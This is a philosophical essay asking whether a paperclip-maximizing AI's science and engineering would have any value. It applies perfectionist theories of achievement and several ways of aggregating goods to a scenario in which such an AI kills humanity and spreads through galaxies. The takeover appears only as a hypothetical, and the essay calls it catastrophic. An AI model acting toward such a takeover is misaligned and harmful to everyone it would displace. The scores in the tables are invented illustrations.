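An efficient AI might leave little behind except answers. In 1973, Bennett showed that a computer can run a program forward, copy the answer, and then run the program backward until its working memory is as it was at the start. In principle, this uses less energy than erasing the intermediate steps. An AI that computed this way might work through an elegant line of reasoning, keep one number for a drill setting, and undo the rest. That would leave no value that depended on a lasting record of the reasoning, but it would not take away any value that lay in the reasoning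 as it happened.

Most of the AI's computing would probably have less value on either count, since a typical result would be something like an instruction to tighten a belt. The computations that produced new science are more plausibly good in themselves, but that depends on the value of knowledge.

The AI might simulate rival civilizations to predict what they would do, and if the simulated people were conscious, their lives could go well or badly. The AI could harm them by making them suffer or by switching them off once it had its prediction. Their happiness would be good for them even if the AI wanted only the forecast, so its value doesn't depend on computation being an impersonal good. A simulated physicist might even love physics for its own sake. She would then value her discoveries as more than a means, unlike the paperclip AI, which values its own only as a means.

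## Excellence in the service of a worthless goal

A simulated physicist who loves physics and a paperclip AI that needs physics for its factories could discover the same law. Perfectionist realists hold that knowledge and achievement are good whether or not anyone values them, so the AI's discovery should be good too. Perhaps the engineering that fills several galaxies with factories is a magnificent achievement. But perfectionists disagree about why excellences are good, and some of their reasons apply to a machine much better than others.

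### What would perfect a paperclip maximizer

*Prudential Perfectionism* treats perfectionism as a theory of what is good for a person. In the theory's traditional form, a being does well by developing the nature of its kind. If the AI's nature is to make paperclips, it does well by making them. Its knowledge of physics would benefit it only by making it a better paperclip maker. A machine whose nature was to count grains of sand could do equally well while knowing almost nothing.

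One could instead say that the AI's nature is to reason and plan, and that paperclips are just what it happens to plan for. Its physics would then develop its nature directly. The orthogonality thesis gives this view some support, since the same intelligence could have served a different goal. But Bostrom also expected such an AI to keep improving its intelligence while protecting its goal. After a thousand upgrades, the desire for paperclips might be all it still shared with the original machine. If a being's nature is whatever stays the same through all its changes, making paperclips is a better candidate for the AI's nature than reasoning and planning.

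If we call the AI a reasoner because we already admire reasoning, its nature gives us no independent evidence that its reasoning is good. Von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success*, argues that perfectionists do something similar with human beings. They claim that human nature explains why knowledge, achievement and so on are good, but they get a plausible list of goods only by letting such a list shape the theory at every stage.

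In 1993, Hurka based the value of knowledge and achievement on human nature. In *Five Questions about Normative Ethics*, Hurka (2014) still stood by his account of the two goods but was more inclined to value them "on their own". He had become less confident that the best explanations of human behavior would pick out all and only the properties worth developing.

This change makes it easier to apply his account to an AI, which no longer has to share human nature. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, perfectionists who start from a list of goods have to explain why some things belong on it and others don't. A perfectionist realist can't leave paperclips off the list just because only the AI cares about them. Hurka has a better reason to leave them off, which is that knowledge and achievement both involve a match between mind and world. Knowledge fits the mind to the world,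 while achievement changes the world to fit the mind. A heap of paperclips therefore isn't good merely because it exists. But an AI that turned several galaxies into exactly what it wanted would have made much of the world match its mind, so this account still seems to count its project as an achievement.

### How the project scores

In a 2024 lecture, Hurka updated the account of practical excellence from *Perfectionism*. On the updated account, an achievement is a goal that someone pursues competently and reaches partly because of that competence. A bad golfer's ball always lands on some precise spot, but that isn't an achievement because the golfer didn't control where it went.

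Hurka measures the value of an achievement largely by its form. A goal is worth more if it has greater extent, a measure he also applies to knowledge, and if the agent reaches it by achieving many other goals as means. To illustrate the second measure, he gives each achieved goal one point for itself and one for every other goal that served as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals score 7 in total. If six of them are means only to the seventh, the total is 13. If one goal has two means, and each of those has two means of its own, the total is 17. Hurka warns that this is only the simplest way to assign numbers.

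The paperclip project does very well on these measures. Its goal has enormous extent, covering several galaxies and perhaps billions of years. It also organizes a vast number of other goals. If the AI industrialized 1,000 star systems, and each required 1,000 tasks, such as building a mine or a power station, the project would organize a million smaller goals.

- The million tasks score 1,000,000.
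- The 1,000 star systems score 1,000 × (1 + 1,000) = 1,001,000.
- The goal of making paperclips scores 1 + 1,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,001,001.

The total is 3,002,001. If the same goals had nothing to do with each other, they would score only 1,001,001.

This total is too generous, because Hurka thinks repetitive means add little. An assembly-line worker may make thousands of movements to earn a day's pay, but they are nearly all the same. So suppose we count each kind of goal only once. The stars fall into 50 types, 980 of the tasks are the same everywhere, and the other 20 are different for each type of star. There are then 980 + (50 × 20) = 1,980 kinds of task, and the scores are:

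- 1,980 for the tasks
- 50 × (1 + 1,000) = 50,050 for the types of star system
- 1 + 50 + 1,980 = 2,031 for the goal of making paperclips

The total falls to 54,061. But a human project with ten parts, each requiring ten different tasks, would score only 321.

Hurka also values a goal that unifies a long stretch of activity. Suppose someone spends four months on the 17-point plan, pursuing one goal at each of its three levels at any time. If only the means in use that month counted, each month would score 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the four months would score 24. The person would score no less by taking up a different overall goal every month. Hurka prefers to count all the means to a goal, whenever the person uses them, which gives 17 a month and 68 altogether. An AI that pursues the same goal of making paperclips for a billion years has this kind of unity to an extreme degree.

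Precision raises the score further. A professional golfer who intends to land the ball within ten feet of the hole achieves more than one who intends only to land it near the green. The AI's factories might place individual atoms where it wanted them.

None of these steps depends on whether paperclips are worth having. Hurka thinks the value of achievement is clearest when the goal has no value of its own. He borrows an analysis of games from Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper*. Golfers want to get a ball into a hole, which is trivial in itself, and they accept rules that forbid them to carry it there. Hurka makes a similar point about business. Building a cola company can be a complex and difficult achievement even if the world is no better for having that brand rather than another.

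The AI might score lower than these calculations suggest, because they assume that it pursues every task itself. A central planner might instead send out one self-copying factory and leave the rest to machines that follow simple rules and have no goals of their own. Hurka notes that a politician can sometimes achieve a very extended goal just by casting a vote in Parliament. The planner's achievement might be similarly simple, even if its effects filled a galaxy.

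An optimizer would also look for plans with fewer steps, and would remove the kind of obstacles that golfers accept. Hurka agrees that elegance seems valuable too, and suggests giving extra credit to a means that serves several goals at once. He is not certain how to combine this with the value of complexity.

### Whether perfectionists should accept the result

A critic could say that a theory must be false if it assigns so much value to a galaxy of paperclips. Routley's entrepreneur, who makes cars that nobody will drive, seems to waste his life no matter how cleverly he organizes his factories.

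But the same reasoning would count against chess. The final position of the pieces is worthless, yet hardly anyone thinks a great player has wasted a lifetime. Hurka mentions that James Griffin thought a valuable achievement had to have an independently good goal. Someone who agrees with Griffin could say that the value of chess lies in the pleasure and companionship it brings. But many people would still admire how a champion played even if the champion had come to hate the game and played only for prize money. If they are right, a worthless goal doesn't make everything done to achieve it worthless.

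So the paperclip project doesn't refute Hurka's account. A perfectionist who values the champion's play should probably accept that some of the AI's planning and engineering is good too. But they needn't accept the enormous totals above. Hurka thinks a belief can gain only so much value from its extent, since otherwise knowing one scientific law would be implausibly more valuable than knowing a particular fact. One could similarly limit how much value a goal gains from the number of means to it.

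Even if the project contains something good, the AI may have been wrong to carry it out. Hurka separates the question of which states are good from the question of which actions are right. But some perfectionists connect the two in a way that should worry anyone who applies their view to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a "superman" version of perfectionism, associated with Nietzsche, in which only the excellence of a few great individuals matters. A less extreme version counts everyone's excellence but gives extra weight to greater excellences. If the AI's achievements count and are far greater than ours, either version might favor giving it our resources.

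The encyclopedia also notes that a purely consequentialist perfectionism could in principle require sacrificing people with little potential for those with more. Perfectionists can avoid this by making their view one part of a wider morality that also includes rights. They would then condemn the AI for violating people's rights, even if it produced more excellence than those people could have.

### Whether anything is difficult for a superintelligence

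Gwen Bradford's account of achievement, developed in *Achievement* (2015) and summarized in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), gives a very different result. On her account, an achievement is a difficult process that competently leads to a product. Riding a helicopter to the top of Everest isn't an achievement, because it isn't difficult. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for someone with one arm. The product can be worthless. Climbing a mountain can be an achievement even though there is nothing especially valuable about being on top of it. So the worthlessness of paperclips isn't a problem for the AI on Bradford's account either.

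The more serious problem is difficulty, which Bradford understands as a matter of effort. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, explains that only effort above a certain intensity counts. Otherwise, a nearly effortless activity could become more difficult than an hour of intense struggle just by lasting long enough. If the threshold is 5 on some scale, an hour of effort at 8 counts for 3, and a billion years at 1 count for nothing. A galaxy of factories that ran without strain would therefore add no difficulty, however many steps were involved.

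It is unclear what would count as effort in a machine. Energy use and the share of capacity in use are both poor measures, since a kettle uses energy and a pocket calculator can run at full capacity without trying to do anything. Bradford treats effort as a basic notion that needs no further analysis. Von Kriegstein points out that she sometimes writes as if effort involves overcoming inner resistance, and wonders how this fits people who are so absorbed in a task that they never have to force themselves. The maximizer would be an extreme case. It never gets tired or bored and is never tempted to do anything else, so if effort requires resistance, it never makes any.

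Bradford explains the value of effort by appealing to the will, which she regards as a deeply characteristic human capacity. The AI has a will in the sense that it acts on its goals, but in Bradford's *Failure* the will includes the ability to exert effort, which the AI may lack. The AI also isn't human, so someone who thought an AI's effort was valuable would have to say that effort is good in any being, and would then need a different explanation of why.

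The AI could still exercise reason, since it would know what it was doing. Bradford thinks the exercise of reason is good, and that an achievement gains further value by uniting reason and will in one process. An effortless project would have only the value of reason. In *Failure*, she also distinguishes achievement from success, which is getting what one set out to get. Peeling a banana and making a sandwich are successes, but they are usually too easy to be achievements. If the AI finds it no harder to fill a galaxy with paperclips, doing so is also a success but not an achievement.

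This seems too harsh. Bradford discusses a virtuoso violinist who effortlessly and flawlessly plays a piece that few others can play. On her account, the performance isn't an achievement because it isn't difficult for him. Hurka objects that, by this standard, the violinist would do better to give up the violin and struggle with something new. Von Kriegstein similarly argues that, by this standard, the swimmer Michael Phelps's Olympic gold medals would be no more of an achievement than a mile swum by a third-grader who tried equally hard.

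Bradford offers conversation as a counterexample to the suggestion that complexity makes things difficult. Speaking one's native language is extremely complex, but people do it easily and don't regard it as an achievement. Hurka is willing to call it an achievement, and thinks we overlook its value because nearly everybody can do it.

Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, takes a position between these two. She imagines equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William has an education and time to write, and produces masterpieces. Judith has to do housework and faces ridicule, and writes only middling sonnets. If effort were what made achievements essentially valuable, Judith's achievement would be greater than the one she could have had with his freedom. Hirji finds this hard to believe. She proposes that an achievement is a process that competently causes a product and tests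 the limit of one of the agent's perfectionist capacities. The will is only one of these capacities, and some of the others, including creativity, are fully expressed only in a particular kind of product.

If the AI has such capacities, Hirji's proposal gives a more believable result than Hurka's scores or Bradford's threshold. Working out the laws of physics might push the AI's reasoning to its limit even if it felt no strain, while running the trillionth factory would not. Most of its achievement would then lie in its research and first designs.

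Bradford's account also helps the argument for byproduct goods, because she thinks a person can achieve something without having it as a goal or even wanting it. In a partly fictional version of the telephone's invention, Alexander Graham Bell tries to make a hearing aid for his wife and mother. He fails, but he still deserves credit for the telephone. If the AI can make an effort at all, its physics could be an achievement even though it only wanted paperclips.

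### Evil products

A project that kills everyone on Earth is much worse than worthless. Bradford accepts that people can achieve evil things, such as an art heist. She considered making an achievement's value conditional on its product not being bad, but this would imply that an elaborate practical joke with mildly bad results had no value as an achievement, which she thought was "schoolmarmish".

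Bradford set out the underlying puzzle in *Evil Achievements and the Principle of Recursion* (2013). According to one of Hurka's principles, pursuing something evil is itself evil, but the pursuit is also part of what makes an achievement good. According to von Kriegstein, Bradford suggests in her book that the process keeps its positive value and the product its negative value, and that combining them adds further negative value. For example, if the planning of a heist is worth 10, the theft −4 and the combination −3, the total is 3. Bradford accepts that an evil achievement could in principle be good overall. Von Kriegstein asks why she tried so hard to avoid very similar conclusions earlier in the book. Whether an evil achievement can be good overall hardly matters in practice for the paperclip project, because no plausible value for clever engineering would outweigh the death of humanity.

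Hurka considers two responses to evil goals. The first is to count the achievement as good and the vice as bad, and hope that the vice outweighs the achievement. The second is to say that an evil goal cancels any value the achievement would have had. The second response doesn't obviously apply to the AI, since its final goal is neutral and the killing is only a means. One could cancel the value of only those steps that aim at something evil, but then the AI's telescopes and power stations would still count as achievements. If one evil step canceled the value of a whole project, many monuments that rulers built with forced labor would not be achievements.

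### Whether the motive matters

The AI does physics only to make paperclips. In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), Hurka developed a theory of how much such a motive matters. He starts with basic goods such as pleasure and knowledge, and basic evils such as pain. Loving a good thing for itself is a further good, and so is hating an evil thing. Loving an evil thing for itself is a further evil, and so is hating a good thing. The theory is recursive, so these rules also apply to their own results. If a physicist's love of knowledge is good, her teacher's pleasure in that love is good too.

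Hurka counts indifference to a good as an evil too. *Vices as Higher-level Evils* classes malice as a pure vice, callousness as a vice of indifference, and selfishness as a vice of disproportion. The maximizer isn't malicious, because it doesn't hate knowledge. But it is indifferent to the value of knowledge, and it cares far more about paperclips, which are neither good nor evil, than about anything good.

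On this theory, the AI's physics can keep its own value. Hurka observes in his lecture that successful research can produce several goods at once. It yields new knowledge, it can be an achievement because it is complex and challenging, and it involves virtue if the researcher wants knowledge for its own sake. The AI's research lacks only the virtue. In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, Hurka defines virtue by its relation to a more basic moral concept. On this approach, love of knowledge is a virtue because knowledge is already good, so knowledge is still good when nobody loves it.

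Hurka also limits how much an attitude can matter. Um (2023) reports his comparative principle that an attitude to something is always less good or evil than the thing itself. For example, if Julie is glad that her friend Chan is enjoying himself, her gladness is less good than his pleasure.

Suppose knowing a theory of physics is worth 100. Under the principle, loving this knowledge must be worth less than 100, and being indifferent to it must be less bad than −100. Within these limits, the values for attitudes in this table are invented.

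| Who knows the theory | Value of the knowledge | Value of the attitude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physicist who loves it for its own sake | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| A machine with no attitudes | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A mind that is indifferent to its value | 100 | −20 | 80 |

Whatever the exact values, a machine with no attitudes has more than half of the physicist's total, because her love is worth less than her knowledge. Indifference can lower the total further but can't reduce it to zero. An unconscious maximizer may belong in the middle row, since a machine that feels nothing arguably isn't callous. If so, a conscious maximizer that didn't care about knowledge would score slightly lower than an unconscious one with the same knowledge of physics.

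The limit would still apply in a thriving human civilization with many people who loved physics, provided they also understood the theory. Ten such people would have knowledge worth 1,000 in total, while their love, at 30 each, would add 300. Love could outweigh knowledge only if most of the people who loved the theory understood little of it.

These results depend on the assumption that knowledge has value of its own. Someone who thinks that only the combination of knowledge and love is good would put 0 in the last two rows.

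Human cases mostly support Hurka. In 1943, as part of American war research, the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, a method for deciding during a test whether there is already enough evidence to stop. It helped inspectors test munitions with fewer samples. Statisticians don't think the mathematics is worse because it was developed for war. But the comparison with the AI's physics is loose, because other people came to value Wald's work, and he may well have enjoyed it himself.

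A closer match would be a mathematician who hates the subject, proves a theorem only to collect a bonus, and shows it only to an employer who wants to use it to aim guns. The secrecy may explain much of the temptation to think that nothing good has happened here apart from the pay. Suppose another mathematician proves the same theorem for the same employer, in equal secrecy, but loves the work. Most people would probably think this mathematician had the better life, but they would have no reason to think the theorem was any better.

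## How much the byproducts would be worth

The last premise of the argument for byproduct goods is that the value of the AI's products would not be negligible. Even if a theorem's value doesn't depend on its discoverer's attitude to mathematics, that value may be small. Whether it is negligible depends on what it is compared with, and people who argue about the paperclip future often make different comparisons.

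### Three comparisons

One can compare the paperclip future with an empty universe, with a future in which people act on humane values, or with one in which nobody builds the AI and humanity stays on Earth.

If the AI's physics has any value, the paperclip future is better than an empty universe, provided it contains nothing bad enough to outweigh the physics. But the AI does not start with an empty universe. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett points out that an AI catastrophe differs from an asteroid strike because an AI civilization would probably replace the human one. The loss is then the difference in value between the two civilizations.

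To measure that difference, Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of human extinction at 0 and the value of a best feasible future, one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, at 1. They define values in between by gambles, so a future is worth 0.36 if it is as good as a 36% chance of a best feasible future and a 64% chance of extinction. They define extinction as the end of humanity without a morally valuable successor. Whether the AI in the paperclip future is such a successor is part of the dispute, so nobody can give that future a 0 just by calling it extinction. It is safer to let 0 stand for an empty universe.

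The three comparisons can give different results for the same future. Suppose an empty universe is worth 0, Earth left alone is worth 5, the paperclip future is worth 8 and a humane future among the stars would be worth 1,000. The paperclip future is better than both an empty universe and Earth left alone, but more than 99% of the value that people could have achieved is lost. If Earth left alone is worth 20 instead, the paperclip future is worse than even that.

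### What the AI destroys

These numbers cover only what each future contains, not the killing that leads to the paperclip future. Barnett thinks human extinction from AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive at the time would die. He doesn't think this would be far worse than the same billions of people dying of old age over several decades, which they already face. He considers it speciesist to care about preserving humanity over and above the lives and preferences of individuals.

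If someone who believes in impersonal goods counts the AI's physics as valuable even though it benefits nobody, they must also count the loss of the paintings, languages and species that the AI destroys. The same standards have to apply to both. Moore thought unseen beauty was worth very little, and that applies to the paintings in an abandoned museum as well as to the curves of the AI's machinery.

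The AI also rules out every future that people might have made. One of Barnett's readers argued that keeping humans in charge preserves options, because they could decide later to let AIs with strange goals spread through the universe. Barnett replied that this assumes human values are special, and that people who might have lived much longer with advanced AI would die during the delay. His reply has some force against a long pause in AI development, but much less here, because the paperclip AI doesn't extend anybody's life.

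One can easily count the excluded futures twice. If a humane future would be worth 0.5 and the paperclip future is worth 0.36, the loss is 0.14. That difference already includes the happiness missing from the paperclip future, so one shouldn't subtract it again. The deaths are a separate matter, and many moral views would forbid the killing even if it led to a better future. A person can therefore think the AI's science has value and still regard its takeover as the worst thing that has ever happened.

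### Five scores

An example with invented scores shows how much the byproducts' value depends on how goods combine. Each score is a fraction of what the best feasible future would contain.

| Good | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.9 | Nearly complete physics, but little history |
| Complexity | 0.6 | Intricate factories, many of them copies |
| Beauty | 0.3 | Some elegant structures and laws, but no art |
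| Happy experience | 0 | The AI feels nothing |
| Relationships | 0 | Nobody cares about anybody |

If the five goods have equal weights and add up, the paperclip future is worth (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.36. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0. If knowledge, complexity and beauty share 1% of the weight equally, and happy experience and relationships share the other 99%, the future is worth 0.01 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.006.

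Equal weights have consequences that few people would accept, though they may look neutral. A universe with perfect scores for knowledge, complexity and beauty, in which nobody had ever been happy or loved anyone, would be worth 0.6, compared with 0.4 for a universe full of happy people who loved each other but without the other three goods. Someone with equal weights should also prefer the paperclip future to a 35% chance of the best feasible future and a 65% chance of an empty universe.

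With equal weights, the paperclip future might even be worth more than a human one. If people spread to the stars but managed only 0.3 on every good, their future would be worth 0.3, less than the paperclip future's 0.36. With 99% of the weight on happy experience and relationships, the human future would still be worth 0.3, but the paperclip future would be worth only 0.006. Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them gives the human future 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, and the paperclip future 0.

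### Adding and multiplying

Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with an example. Someone might have good health, close friends and plenty of money, but also severe depression. This person has only one problem, yet their wellbeing may be much closer to a typical person's than to that of someone for whom everything goes well. Averaging the separate factors would understate how much one of them can lower wellbeing.

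They also describe a simple model in which each factor is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average score is 0.5, but the expected product is only about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others is worth about 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth about 0.48. So multiplying the factors gives most human futures a low value too, though not as low as that of the paperclip future.

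The paperclip future would still score close to 0 if happy experience and relationships scored slightly above 0. If each scored 0.01, the product would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.000016.

But the example of depression supports something weaker than full multiplication, because depression can make a life much worse without making everything else in it worthless. If a depressed scientist discovers a cure for a disease, or is a good friend to someone, that still seems to count for something. Multiplication also gives the wrong result when two scores are negative. If a future scored −0.5 for experience and −0.5 for relationships, its misery and hatred would together contribute +0.25.

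One could combine the two methods by giving each good a little value on its own and most of its value only in combination with the others. If 1% of the total comes from the simple average and 99% from the product, the paperclip future is worth 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036. The combined method is close to Moore's idea of organic unity, and it fits the common reaction that the AI's physics is worth something but not much.

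### Larger futures and limits on value

Another problem with the example's fixed weights is that some goods grow with the size of a civilization and others don't. Total happiness roughly doubles when the number of happy people doubles, but an AI doesn't know twice as much physics just because it has twice as many factories.

Suppose that a complete theory of physics is worth as much as a billion happy lives. The theory is then worth a tenth as much as the lives in a future with ten billion happy people, but only a billionth as much as the lives in a future with a billion billion. The larger the best feasible future is, the smaller the share of its value that comes from discoveries, which only have to be made once. A humane civilization as large as the paperclip civilization would have both the science and the happy people, so the paperclip civilization's science is less important than its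 size may make it look.

If we instead count every copy of the theory, the AI could double the value of its physics by storing the library twice, which is hard to believe.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views on which the greatest achievable value is proportional to the resources available. They estimate that people could affect at most about 20 billion galaxies. On these views, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, and an AI that stopped after five galaxies could achieve at most about one four-billionth, even if it used every atom perfectly.

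The AI would not use every atom perfectly, and they expect this to matter a great deal, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. They also cite a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Intensity isn't the same as value, so this is weak evidence. But if some uses of matter are hundreds of times better than others, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the layout of a paperclip factory were one of the best.

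Value might also have a ceiling. Suppose one unit is the amount of good in a happy civilization around a single star, and the value of *x* units is *x*/(*x* + 1). One unit is then worth 0.5, and nothing can be worth more than 1. If the best feasible future contains a million units, it is worth 0.999999. If the paperclip future contains 0.6% as much good, it has 6,000 units and is worth about 0.9998. With a ceiling that low, the paperclip future would be almost as good as the best one, because enough minor goods would get about as close to the limit as a great civilization would. But byproducts that stop accumulating, as knowledge of physics probably would, might never reach 6,000 units.

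The deaths on Earth could also change the result. Suppose they amount to one unit of bad. Subtracting bad from good before applying the formula leaves 5,999 units, which are still worth about 0.9998. If good and bad have separate ceilings, the deaths are worth −0.5 and the total falls to about 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate ceilings more natural. With a single total, a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally bad things would come to 0, but adding one happy solar system would make the future mostly great.

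A ceiling on the value of the whole universe would make less difference. The universe may contain a vast number of distant civilizations, in which case whatever happens near Earth would change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small change, so value would again be nearly proportional to resources.

### What becomes of the fragility thesis

Yudkowsky's claim that a future not shaped by human values would contain "almost nothing of worth" doesn't specify a comparison. If the best feasible future is worth a trillion happy lives, a future with 0.6% of that value is still worth six billion. The fragility thesis could therefore be true of the share of possible value achieved but false of the total amount, which could be enormous.

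| How value adds up | Value of the paperclip future | The fragility thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Five goods with equal weights | 0.36 | False |
| Knowledge, complexity and beauty share 1% of the weight | 0.006 | True of the share, but possibly false of the amount |
| Multiplication | 0 | True, and many human futures would also be worth little |
| No ceiling, and each discovery counts once | Close to 0 | True of the share, more clearly so in larger universes |
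| One low ceiling on all goods together | Close to 1 if the byproducts keep accumulating | False, unless bad things count separately |

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a way to argue for the thesis without starting from a list of goods. Suppose that two ways of scoring futures, one correct and one slightly wrong, mostly agree about familiar cases. A powerful optimizer using the wrong one searches a much larger set of possibilities, and at the extremes the two scores may be unrelated. The future it rates best should then be about as good, by the correct score, as one picked at random. If a random arrangement of matter is worthless, so is that future. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, and thinks its supporters need to say much more about when and why the two scores diverge.

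Byproduct goods are a reason to doubt the comparison with a random arrangement. Hardly any random arrangement of matter contains a power station, let alone a record of the laws of physics, but an optimizer reliably produces both because they are useful. This applies only to useful things, so happy experience and relationships still score zero in the example. And because the goal of making paperclips isn't a slightly wrong version of human values, even a lazy paperclip maximizer would have no reason to make anyone happy.

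Carlsmith also reports AI researcher Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are special kinds of small difference. Removing boredom or consciousness from a set of values deletes something important, whereas most small errors might only distort it. An AI that valued friendship a little less than people do might still create a wonderful future. If Grace is right, the thesis is too strong for many AIs with nearly human values, but the paperclip maximizer's values are not nearly human.

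Carlsmith adds that human beings may fail the same test. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with lives in a perfect simulation, although Yudkowsky thinks either would destroy nearly all value. Someone who wants to maximize happiness and someone who only wants to prevent suffering may agree about most things today, but with complete control of the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second might leave it empty. The comparison with a humane future is therefore less definite until people agree on whose humane values to use. If most futures shaped by other people's values would be nearly worthless by one's own standards, an AI takeover makes less difference to the expected value of the future. Carlsmith, however, thinks a great many people would produce something far better than paperclips.

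Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Losing the Future* that the main reason to expect any specific feature of life or minds in the distant future is that something wants it to be there. This is more careful than the link Yudkowsky drew between aims and results in his 2009 essay, because it allows for things that appear only because they are useful. They also think a future in which AIs filled the galaxies with tiny brains feeling only pleasure would be a tragedy compared with the richer future people could have had. With equal weights, perfect happiness and nothing else would be worth only 0.2, less than the paperclip future's 0.36. Yudkowsky and Soares probably wouldn't accept that ranking.

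An outcome that makes up a tiny fraction of the possibilities can still be likely if something selects for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people design them to fly. Very few possible genomes produce wings, yet flight evolved too. This second example fits byproduct goods well, because natural selection kept wings for their usefulness to animals, not because flight was valuable in itself. True theories of physics are also a tiny fraction of possible theories, but an optimizer could arrive at them because they are useful. Social animals may have come to care for each other because it was useful too, but a maximizer with no equals would have little use for friendship.

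### When one isn't sure how to add

Most people are not certain how goods combine. Suppose someone has 10% credence in equal weights and 90% in views that give the paperclip future no value. The expected value seems to be 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.036. This person thinks the future would contain either 36% of the attainable value or none, not 3.6%, and so gives the fragility thesis a 90% chance of being true.

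The calculation also needs a common scale for the different views. It gives each view's best future the value 1, which assumes that the same amount is at stake under every view. But nothing within a moral view fixes the size of its units, since doubling every value leaves its ranking of futures and gambles unchanged. Anyone averaging two views therefore has to decide how many units of one equal a unit of the other.

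Let *s* be the value of the best feasible future on the equal-weights view, divided by its value on the other views. The expected value of the paperclip future, as a share of the expected value of the best one, is then:

(0.1 × *s* × 0.36) / (0.1 × *s* + 0.9)

| What is at stake | *s* | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| As much on the equal-weights view as on the others | 1 | 0.036 |
| Five times as much on the equal-weights view | 5 | 0.13 |
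| A thousand times as much on the equal-weights view | 1,000 | 0.36 |
| A thousand times as much on the other views | 0.001 | 0.00004 |

A natural argument for setting *s* at 5 assumes that the other 90% is credence in hedonism and that happiness has the same value on both views. The hedonist counts only happiness, while someone with equal weights counts four more goods, each worth just as much. The best feasible future is then worth five times as much on the equal-weights view. But a hedonist could object that a view shouldn't have more influence over the decision just because it counts more goods.

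Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss several ways to set a common scale, and think it implausible to assume that all views agree on the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future, although the figure of 0.036 depends on something very similar. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe within reach was more than a billion times larger than people had believed. On views that put no ceiling on value, this made the best feasible future vastly better. Keeping its value at 1 would shrink every smaller benefit on those views by the same factor. The views would then have almost no influence on ordinary choices, and it seems absurd that a moral view should matter less because the universe turned out to be bigger.

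They find it more plausible to equalize how widely each view's values typically vary, or to look for judgments that two views share, as in the happiness example. They don't draw a strong conclusion about which method is right, and different methods can recommend different choices. So 0.036 is one of many defensible answers, even for someone who is sure about the 10%.

### If the AIs have lives of their own

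The case for a valuable alien future depends heavily on whether the AIs can be happy. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) responds to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. As he reads them, they think joy is rare among possible minds, so training is unlikely to produce AIs that feel it. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would imply that our human descendants will be joyless, because natural selection and culture will also change them in unpredictable ways. He thinks joy is probably common.

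The comparison with human descendants is only partly convincing. Culture has often changed what people enjoy, but it hasn't removed their ability to enjoy things, which depends on inherited brains that an AI doesn't have. Still, if Hanson is right that joy is common, the score of 0 for happy experience could be badly wrong. If it should be 0.5, the value of the paperclip future rises from 0.36 to 0.46 with equal weights, and from 0.006 to about 0.25 when happy experience and relationships equally share 99% of the weight. Under the second weighting, a moderately happy AI population adds far more value than all of the physics and machinery.

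In a more detailed case of this kind, Barnett imagines a civilization of conscious paperclip makers who get real satisfaction from each paperclip. He doesn't see why their desire for paperclips is less worthy than a person's desire for a luxury watch. He thinks consciousness is unlikely to be rare, partly because many people believe octopuses are conscious, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a very simple flatworm. He adds that if what matters is getting what one wants, it may not matter much whether the AIs are conscious.

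If value comes from satisfying desires, the paperclip AI's physics matters only as a means, and a civilization that satisfied the same desires with less science would be just as good. The value also depends heavily on how many minds there are. A galaxy run by a single AI might contain one satisfied desire, even if that desire was for a trillion trillion paperclips, while a galaxy of independent factory managers might contain billions of them.

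Barnett quotes a more skeptical passage by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought people were too quick to picture AIs as humanity's children, spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art. Christiano found it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing something like profit. Barnett answers that AIs trained mostly on human writing will probably pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. That is a reason to expect fewer paperclip maximizers, but it doesn't add value to the future one would create.

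Barnett also doubts that human control would produce much more consciousness. He expects people to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families, and to build conscious AI workers only if those are cheaper than unconscious ones. Happy experience would then be largely a byproduct in a human future too. One reader strongly disagreed, arguing that a few people who deliberately used their resources to create good lives might account for most of the value. Even on Barnett's assumptions, a human future would contain the people the workers served.

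Feelings that arise because they are useful may be unpleasant. Another reader suggested that fear and stress might help intelligent minds work, even if they had little use for pain. Suppose the score for experience in the paperclip future is −0.1 because its workers are slightly more miserable than happy. With equal weights, the future is still worth 0.34. With 99% of the weight on experience and relationships, its value falls from 0.006 to about −0.04, so the workers' mild unhappiness outweighs everything the AI learned or built.
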